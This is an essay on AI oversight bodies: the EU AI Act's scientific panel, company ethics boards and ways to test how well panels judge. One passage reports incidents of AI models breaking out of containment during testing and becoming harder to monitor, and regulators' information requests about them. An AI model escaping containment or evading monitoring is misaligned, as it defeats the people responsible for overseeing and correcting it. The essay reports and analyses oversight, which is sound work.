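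The rules do less to secure the panel's independence from the regulator. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat. The Commission appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and chooses which members do each task. It pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare a warning on their own initiative apparently receive only expenses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel, had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Close contact surely helps the AI Office to get good advice, but it is less helpful when members have to tell the AI Office that it has overlooked a danger.

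### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest instrument is its formal warning, the qualified alert. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

| | Information request | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks | Members, on their own initiative |
| Support needed | A third of the members (20 of 60) | A simple majority of the members (31 of 60) |
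| Grounds | The rapporteur can't do the task without the information | Reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk |
| Time for the AI Office to respond | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| If the AI Office agrees | The Commission may put the request to the company | The AI Office can seek information, evaluate the model or request safety measures |
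| If it refuses | It must give the panel its reasons | It closes the alert |

The legal conditions for systemic risk depend on a model's capabilities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. An alert on this ground can therefore bring a model under stricter duties even if it hasn't yet done anything alarming.

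The AI Office has to decide on an alert within two weeks, but it doesn't have to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, which gives the text of the law, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The regulation does not require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert or to give them to the panel. ICCL had asked for deadlines and for the AI Office to publish its reasons when it grants or refuses the panel's requests, but the Commission added only the deadlines.

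A less obvious weakness is that only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the confidential evidence a company sends in response to a request. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the people voting for one would have to rely on their colleagues' account of that evidence. Companies have real secrets to protect, but ICCL points out that every member is already bound by professional secrecy. A sensible compromise would be to let any member who has to vote read the material in a secure room.

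The AI Office has substantial powers if it chooses to act. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit using these powers had 36 people, according to the same report, so the panel's help is likely to matter.

### The special meeting of October 2026

The breach at Hugging Face was the panel's first serious case. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The members discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models, AI systems that help improve their successors, and whether models were becoming harder to monitor.

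The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were technically harder to monitor.

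The Commission had not announced a qualified alert by 25 November, when it published its account of the panel's latest meeting. An alert could exist without the public knowing, since the rules don't clearly require anyone to announce one. But the members may have seen no need for one, because the AI Office was already investigating and an alert is most useful when a regulator is reluctant to investigate.

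Raising concerns through the AI Office's own questions was quicker for the panel than collecting 31 votes, and the concerns reached the companies within weeks. But outsiders can't tell which questions the members proposed or whether the AI Office left any out. A qualified alert would at least have committed a majority of the panel to a reasoned statement about the risk.

The case also needs the panel's lawyers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Engineers can establish what the agents did, but not whether the law applied to them at the time. Some campaigners want the Commission to do more than ask questions, whatever the panel does. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the Commission to follow up, where necessary, with evaluations, fines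 and removal from the market.

### Three bodies that companies set up

The EU panel's members at least don't owe their seats to the companies they watch. Members of a company's own body usually do, and three examples show how much this can matter.

Google chose eight outsiders for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, planned four meetings for that year, and promised to publish a summary of the discussions. It closed the council a week after announcing it, before the first meeting. Employees had objected to members such as the president of a conservative think tank, and they may have been right, but the other members had no say in whether Google closed the council.

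Axon, the police equipment company, had an ethics board that worked well for a time. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Schuett and colleagues say Axon decided this without consulting the board. In their resignation statement, the members gave a slightly different account, writing that they had considered only a narrower use by police and had pleaded with Axon to hold back when they learned of the larger plan.

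Nine members, most of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project. Their advice had not persuaded the company to do so. Resigning put pressure on Axon, but the members could do it only once. Axon later set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which became an oversight committee of the company's board in September 2024, has much more formal power. Senior managers brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. The Decoder lists four members, none of them an ethicist: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer.

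heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how the committee could be independent when all four members also sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI partly answered this in October 2025, when it restructured. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The agreement also lets the committee order safeguards, or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is the kind of power that most ethics boards lack. Outsiders can't judge how the committee uses it, because Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release.

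| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Google's advisory council | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI's board, from among its own directors | Google | Axon |
| Access | Briefings from senior managers before major releases | None, because it never met | Product plans, though not always in time to influence them |
| Power to delay a release | Yes | No | No |
| Publicity | OpenAI published some early recommendations, but the proceedings are confidential | Google promised a summary | The board published reports, and members explained their resignations |
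| Removal | The board can change the membership | Google closed the whole council | Most members left by choice, and Axon replaced the board |

Even complete legal authority can fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that heise reports was partly about safety. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. A committee that halts an important release might face similar pressure from staff and investors who hold shares whose value depends on that release.

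### When employees talk to outsiders

An expert body depends on company employees who will tell it what official reports leave out, whatever its powers. On 9 October 2026, the day of the EU panel's special meeting, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

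OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, but he said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

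Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide between these accounts, and parts of both could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Companies also have good reasons for some of these rules, since a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Whichever account is right, a researcher at OpenAI who now finds a mistake in a report to METR may well hesitate to mention it.

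A body should settle this with the company before starting work. Their agreement could name the staff who may speak to members without a manager present, list the few subjects that need special handling, and provide a secure channel for those. It could also require someone outside the company to review any plan to discipline an employee over such a conversation. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, but warn that it could easily make things worse if it handles this badly. People who work with AI providers in Europe can also report violations of the AI Act through a confidential channel that the European Commission opened in August.

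### Advice or command

Companies can ignore an advisory body's verdicts, as Axon did. Making the verdicts binding might prevent this, but it also gives a company a stronger motive to choose members who won't cause trouble and to control what they see.

A rough calculation shows how a company could cancel out the benefit of a binding verdict by weakening the body that gives it. If an independent advisory body recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the company follows its advice 60% of the time, together they stop 48% of dangerous releases (0.8 × 0.6). If the verdict is binding, but the company has appointed more compliant members and shown them less, the body might recognise the danger only 50% of the time. It would then stop 50% of dangerous releases, which is hardly any better. If the company instead followed the independent body's advice 90% of the time, 72% of dangerous releases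 would be stopped, considerably more than under the binding verdict.

Nobody knows the real percentages. A company's choice of members is one possible problem. Another, which Schuett and colleagues point out, is that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A veto probably makes this worse, because staff can assume the board would have stopped anything dangerous. But an advisory body that expects to be ignored may find it hard to recruit good members or persuade them to read a long report.

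According to heise, Meta must follow the rulings of its Oversight Board, whose members hold no other position at the company. Most of those rulings concern individual posts, so they are weak evidence that an AI developer would accept a binding decision to stop a new model. Restoring a deleted photograph costs Meta almost nothing, whereas stopping a model could cost its developer billions. The developer therefore has far more reason to influence who sits on a board with that power.

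Giving an expert body binding power over a company makes most sense when the company controls neither the appointments nor the evidence. A regulator or an independent foundation could appoint the members for fixed terms. Only whoever appoints them should be able to remove them, and only for misconduct and with published reasons. The body's own analyst should have direct access to the company's records. Without these protections, an advisory body that can publish its objections is probably worth more than a body with binding power that can't publish them.

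A power to delay seems a good middle course for a body reviewing the release of an advanced model. A majority of its members could hold up a release for, say, 30 days while the company answered their objections or ran more tests. The company could then go ahead only if its chief executive signed a written reply and published it beside the body's verdict, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Members could use this power without being certain of the danger, and the company would have less reason to fill the body with friends than if members had a veto. The body should also send its verdict to a regulator and the company at the same time, as was done with the letter about AstraZeneca's vaccine.

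This would not be enough for a model that could kill thousands of people, because a company under pressure might wait out the 30 days. A public regulator, which answers to courts and elected politicians, should have the power to refuse such a release outright, and the expert body should advise the regulator. Where no such regulator exists, the members should at least know before they accept their seats that the company can overrule them, and they should have its written agreement that they may resign and say why.

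## How to tell whether a body judges well

It is hard to tell from outcomes whether an expert body with the power to delay a release uses that power well. Nobody sees whether a blocked model would have done harm, and a release may have turned out harmless by luck.

People still make claims about outcomes. In June 2024, an official said the work of the committee that advises West Midlands Police, in England, on data and AI was the reason the region had faced "minimal concerns" about such projects, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). That may be true, but nobody knows how many concerns there would have been without the committee.

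### Why one outcome says so little

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even if the person who made it could not have known the result. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still made a bad decision.

Suppose a careful body approves models that each have a 2% chance of causing serious harm, while a careless body approves models that each have a 10% chance. An observer starts out thinking that a given body is equally likely to be either kind. If the body approves one model and it causes no serious harm, the probability that the body is careful rises only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or 52%. After 20 such releases in a row, the probability is about 85%, but at four major releases a year that takes five years.

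One disaster is more informative, because it is five times as likely with the careless body. But even the careful body has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one disaster in 20 releases, and many people would want to abolish it after one.

### Checking against later results

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check a data monitoring committee's (DMC's) decision against later trials of the same treatment. Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate its effect, since a trial is most likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance favours the treatment. Pocock notes that in a review of such trials, the median number of events, such as deaths or heart attacks, was 66 when they stopped. With 66 events, reaching a P value of 0.001 takes a split of at least 46 to 20 between the groups. This means a 57% reduction in risk, which few treatments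 achieve.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, measured the exaggeration by simulating a million trials, so they knew the true effect of every drug. About 4.7% of the trials crossed the boundary at their only interim analysis. In those trials, the drug typically seemed to prevent 55% of events but really prevented 39%. A stricter boundary reduced the exaggeration surprisingly little. Trial size mattered more, and in large trials the typical exaggeration was only about two percentage points. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* puts the average exaggeration in real trials at about 30%.

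The committees may still have judged well. A data monitoring committee has to decide whether patients should go on receiving what looks like the worse treatment, and it can be right about that even if the estimated benefit is too large. Fewer than 1% of the drugs in Liu and Garrison's stopped trials were actually harmful. Pocock sees little need for researchers to publish corrected estimates, partly because a committee considers much more than the statistical boundary when it stops a trial.

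This is a good defence of the decision to stop, but it doesn't help doctors who must later weigh an exaggerated benefit against side effects. The 1% figure also depends on the simulation's assumption that only 5% of new drugs do harm, a number that came from a panel of eight doctors and pharmacists.

An AI body should expect a similar exaggeration when it blocks a model. If it blocks every model that completes more than 30% of its hacking tasks, some of those models will have scored above their usual level by chance. On average, the blocked models will score lower on a retest even if nobody has changed them. A developer may call the lower score proof that the body overreacted, but scores would drop this way even if the body had set exactly the right limit.

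Other experts' later actions are also evidence of whether a body judged well. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* is a plan to look for similar trials that began or continued after 210 trials had stopped early. By continuing, investigators implicitly reject the view that giving patients the older treatment has become unethical. Likewise, if a body blocks a model and another company releases a similar one, the second model's record is a guide to what the first would have done, though only a rough one, because the companies may have different safeguards and customers.

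Committees that award research grants have a worse record of predicting later outcomes. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that panel scores at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) poorly predict how productive funded projects become. Grant panels also share the AI body's main difficulty, because nobody sees what most of the rejected projects would have achieved.

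### Giving the same case to several panels

Agreement between panels is easier to measure, because nobody has to know the right answer. Gale, Hyde and Modi sent 12 British research ethics committees the same application, for a trial of whether to stop feeding premature babies during blood transfusions (*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, 2016). The chairs had agreed to take part in such an exercise, but the members did not know which application was the test. Nine committees approved it, and three rejected it because parents who didn't want their baby to take part would have to opt out.

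In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two larger exercises, in which the committees knew they were being compared. The last column below shows how often two committees picked at random would have reached different verdicts.

| Application | Committees | Verdicts | Two committees would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 41% |
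| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 rejected | 51% |
| Boxes to help babies sleep safely beside parents | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 rejected | 39% |

The committees' reasons varied even more. Trace and Kolstoe found 130 separate themes in the minutes on herbal medicine, and only eight of them came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe propose a consistency score, the share of a committee's themes that most other committees also raised. It averaged 0.23 for herbal medicine and 0.35 for the sleep boxes. The score helps to spot arbitrary demands, but a committee also scores lower when it notices a real danger that the others missed.

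We can't tell from one application whether committees distinguish good proposals from bad ones. If they ignored what they read and rejected a quarter of applications at random, we would still expect a 9–3 split. A better test is to give two panels the same large set of cases.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021 they disagreed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Two committees deciding at random would have disagreed on only about 35%, because the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of its papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that in 2014 the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were the best. In 2021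 one committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Discussion within panels may make different panels agree less with each other. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and gave them 25 real cancer research applications, most of which went to at least three panels. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between them.

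One application shows how this can happen. Before their discussions, two panels each gave it an average score of 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In the first panel, all three assigned reviewers had already moved to 4 when the chair remarked that this was still a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. One reviewer then changed to 5, and the other two followed. Each panel had worked out for itself what the scores meant, and the second panel's average stayed at 3.

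The study was small, and only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. It is still a reason for caution in mixed bodies, because members may leave a meeting feeling that they have agreed on what "low risk" means when another body might have agreed just as firmly on a different meaning.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Two panels assessed the same 60 fellowship applications for an Australian funder and made the same decision on 83% of them, far more often than chance would explain. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability. Reviewers' general harshness or leniency accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular application or had no clear source. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore expect small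 gains from clearer criteria and more structured reviews, and little from changing reviewers' behaviour alone.

More reading may not help much either. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment in which a Dutch funder duplicated eight panels. Two panelists who had both read the full proposals agreed on which of two applicants was better 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When one of them had seen only a CV and a one-paragraph summary, they agreed 55.2% of the time. That 3.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

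Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch one another's mistakes. Panels can also agree and be wrong, especially if they all trust the same misleading report. Frequent disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of a bad process than agreement is of a good one. To check for it, a body could have a second panel review one or two of its cases each year without seeing the first panel's verdict. If the two panels often differ, the outcome for a developer depends on who happened to be on the panel.

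### Scoring forecasts

A body can also make predictions that somebody will be able to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a body makes three forecasts about a newly released model:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
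|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers will get past the safety filter within 30 days | 70% | Yes | (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 |
| The model will complete more than 30% of a new set of hacking tasks | 20% | Yes | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 |
| The developer will confirm a serious attack within 90 days | 5% | No | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 |

The Brier score is (0.09 + 0.64 + 0.0025)/3, or about 0.244. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25, so the body did barely better than someone who knew nothing. The hacking forecast accounts for about 87% of the score, so three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by.

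The squaring gives members a reason to be honest. If a member believes the probability is p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes.

Many questions about AI risk are settled within a few months. A security specialist can forecast whether hired testers will break a safeguard, and an evaluator can forecast the result of an upcoming test. A lawyer could predict whether a regulator will open an inquiry, and a clinic manager could predict whether clinics will report AI-written fraud. Someone outside the developer should decide what happened, because a developer that misses attacks would make a forecast that underestimated the risk look accurate.

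Forecasts are much less useful for testing a body's judgment about the worst dangers. Suppose 1% of models cause a disaster. A forecaster who correctly says 1% every time will average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says the risk is zero will average 0.0100. Telling them apart would take an enormous number of releases, even though the second forecaster's advice would be disastrous. A good record on filters and hacking tests makes a body's estimate of a catastrophe somewhat more credible, but it can't confirm the estimate.

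Forecasts can change what they predict. If a body warns of an attack and the company adds a safeguard in response, the attack may not happen, and the warning will look like a mistake. Members should state which safeguards each forecast assumes, and nobody should score the forecast if those safeguards change. Scoring forecasts also cannot show whether an ethicist is right about who ought to bear a risk.

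### Planting mistakes in a mock case

A mock case lets a body make mistakes without hurting anyone. The organisers write a realistic file for a fictional model, plant mistakes in it, and later check whether the body caught them. They might write in the summary that the model completed 10 of 60 hacking tasks, when the records show 10 of 40. In the legal section, they might describe a reporting duty as voluntary. In the ethical section, they might write that everyone at risk has consented, when the customers have but the patients of the hospitals that buy the model have not.

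The organisers should record who found each mistake as well as how many the group found. An engineer who notices the problem with consent, or an ethicist who notices the changed total, has learned something from the other field. If members find mistakes only in their own fields, the body is working as two separate panels.

A body could find every mistake by objecting to everything, so some of the files it reviews should contain no mistakes. Suppose one panel finds eight of ten planted mistakes and raises two false alarms, while another finds nine and raises fifteen. The second panel finds one more mistake, but a developer would waste weeks answering its false alarms.

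Most files should also be close calls, because all panels will look competent if every mock model is obviously dangerous. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the best. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, suspects that reviewers would agree more easily on which projects have critical flaws than on which is best.

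Members who know that a case is fictional may examine it more closely than a real one. Gale and colleagues avoided this by hiding their test among ordinary applications, and an AI body could agree to receive one disguised case a year. But only 27 of the 88 ethics committees invited to join the study agreed, and they may have been the more confident ones. Disguising a case would also be harder in AI, because members would probably wonder why they had never heard of the model.

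The imitation game could test fluency more directly. In it, judges try to tell a practitioner from an outsider by their answers alone. Evaluators would question the body's lawyers and ethicists about test results, and outside lawyers and ethicists would question its engineers about liability and consent. With ten judges per member, eight or more correct guesses would happen by luck only about 5% of the time, so that result would be a good reason for more training. The ethics judges should come from several schools of thought. If they were all utilitarians, for example, an engineer could fail for not sounding like one.

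Members should also grade other people's answers, as Collins did, because a lawyer who can't pass as an evaluator but reliably picks the best answers is probably fluent enough. But neither exercise shows whether she gives those answers the right weight when a company is waiting for a verdict.

### What studies of AI review bodies have measured

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures how accurate or consistent a mixed AI oversight body's judgments are. Existing studies mostly measure whether people value a body and whether it changes projects.

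The West Midlands committee mixes police representatives, members of the public, and academics in fields such as law, computer science and ethics. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied its influence through 26 interviews and the committee's own documents. They concluded that such a committee can contribute to the validity and responsible use of police AI if it has a clear role, visible support from senior officials, and enough time to understand the technology. The advice is plausible, but the study didn't test whether the committee's recommendations were right. Marion Oswald, who led the study, has also chaired the committee since it began, which gave the researchers unusual knowledge of how it works but makes an independent study more desirable.

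Stanford University requires researchers who want certain AI grants to go through an Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel discusses a project's possible harms to society. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey or gave interviews, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, says in Stanford's *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

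These results show that researchers tolerate the review and listen to it, but not that its judgments are correct. A panel can persuade someone to make a project worse, and researchers may be happy to return to a panel that asks little of them. Stanford had been running the review for five years by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), so someone could now go back to the early proposals and check which predicted problems occurred and which problems the panel failed to predict.

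Collecting opinions about consistency is also easier than measuring it. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) asked researchers about reforming the ethics committees of computer security conferences. The researchers liked the idea of a single board for the four leading conferences, partly because they expected it to be more consistent. Having each existing committee review the same ten papers would show how inconsistent they are now.

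### An experiment that could settle more

A direct test would give the same case files to panels with different mixes of expertise. It would need about 120 people, 64 with technical backgrounds and 56 with legal or ethical ones. The organisers would assign them at random to five-person panels, of which eight would be technical, eight normative and eight mixed, with three technical and two normative members on each mixed panel. Random assignment matters because engineers who volunteer for a mixed panel may already be more willing than others to listen to ethicists.

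Each panel would review 12 files over two days, about an hour per file. Four would describe real models from a few years ago whose later history the organisers know, with names and details changed. Four would describe fictional models and each contain three planted mistakes, one technical, one legal and one ethical. Two would contain no planted mistakes. The last two would repeat earlier cases with a different developer's name and new wording, to test whether the panel gives the same verdict twice.

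Before any discussion, all members would privately write down their verdict, their reasons, any mistakes they had found and their forecasts. The panel would then discuss the file and do the same as a group. The organisers would compare:

| Outcome | Measure | Result that would favour mixed panels |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of mistakes | Planted mistakes found in each field, and false alarms | They find about as many technical mistakes as technical panels, and more of the others |
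| Agreement | How often panels of the same type reach the same verdict, before and after discussion | Discussion brings different mixed panels closer together |
| Forecasts | Brier score on the later history of the real models | They score at least as well as technical panels |
| Consistency | Same verdict on a repeated case | They change their verdicts less often |
| Reasons | Marks from outsiders who don't know which type of panel wrote them | Both technical and normative markers find their reasons clearer |

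The organisers could also use the private notes for another comparison, without collecting new data. They could combine the notes of three members of a technical panel with those of two members of a normative panel that never met with it, and count all the mistakes those five people found. If real mixed panels find no more mistakes than groups assembled this way, a company could collect separate reports instead of holding a meeting. If the mixed panels find fewer, the discussion is suppressing what members know.

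Eight panels of each type could probably reveal a 20-percentage-point difference in the share of mistakes found, but not a 5-point difference. Some members may recognise the real models, so the organisers should ask about this afterwards and exclude the affected answers. The panels would also consist of strangers with no company pressing them for an answer, so the experiment would test their judgment under easier conditions than a real release.

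The cost seems manageable. Pier and colleagues paid their reviewers $500 each. Paying 120 people $1,000 each for two days would cost $120,000 plus travel. A smaller trial could come first, with two panels of each type and four files, mainly to check whether the planted mistakes are too easy to spot.
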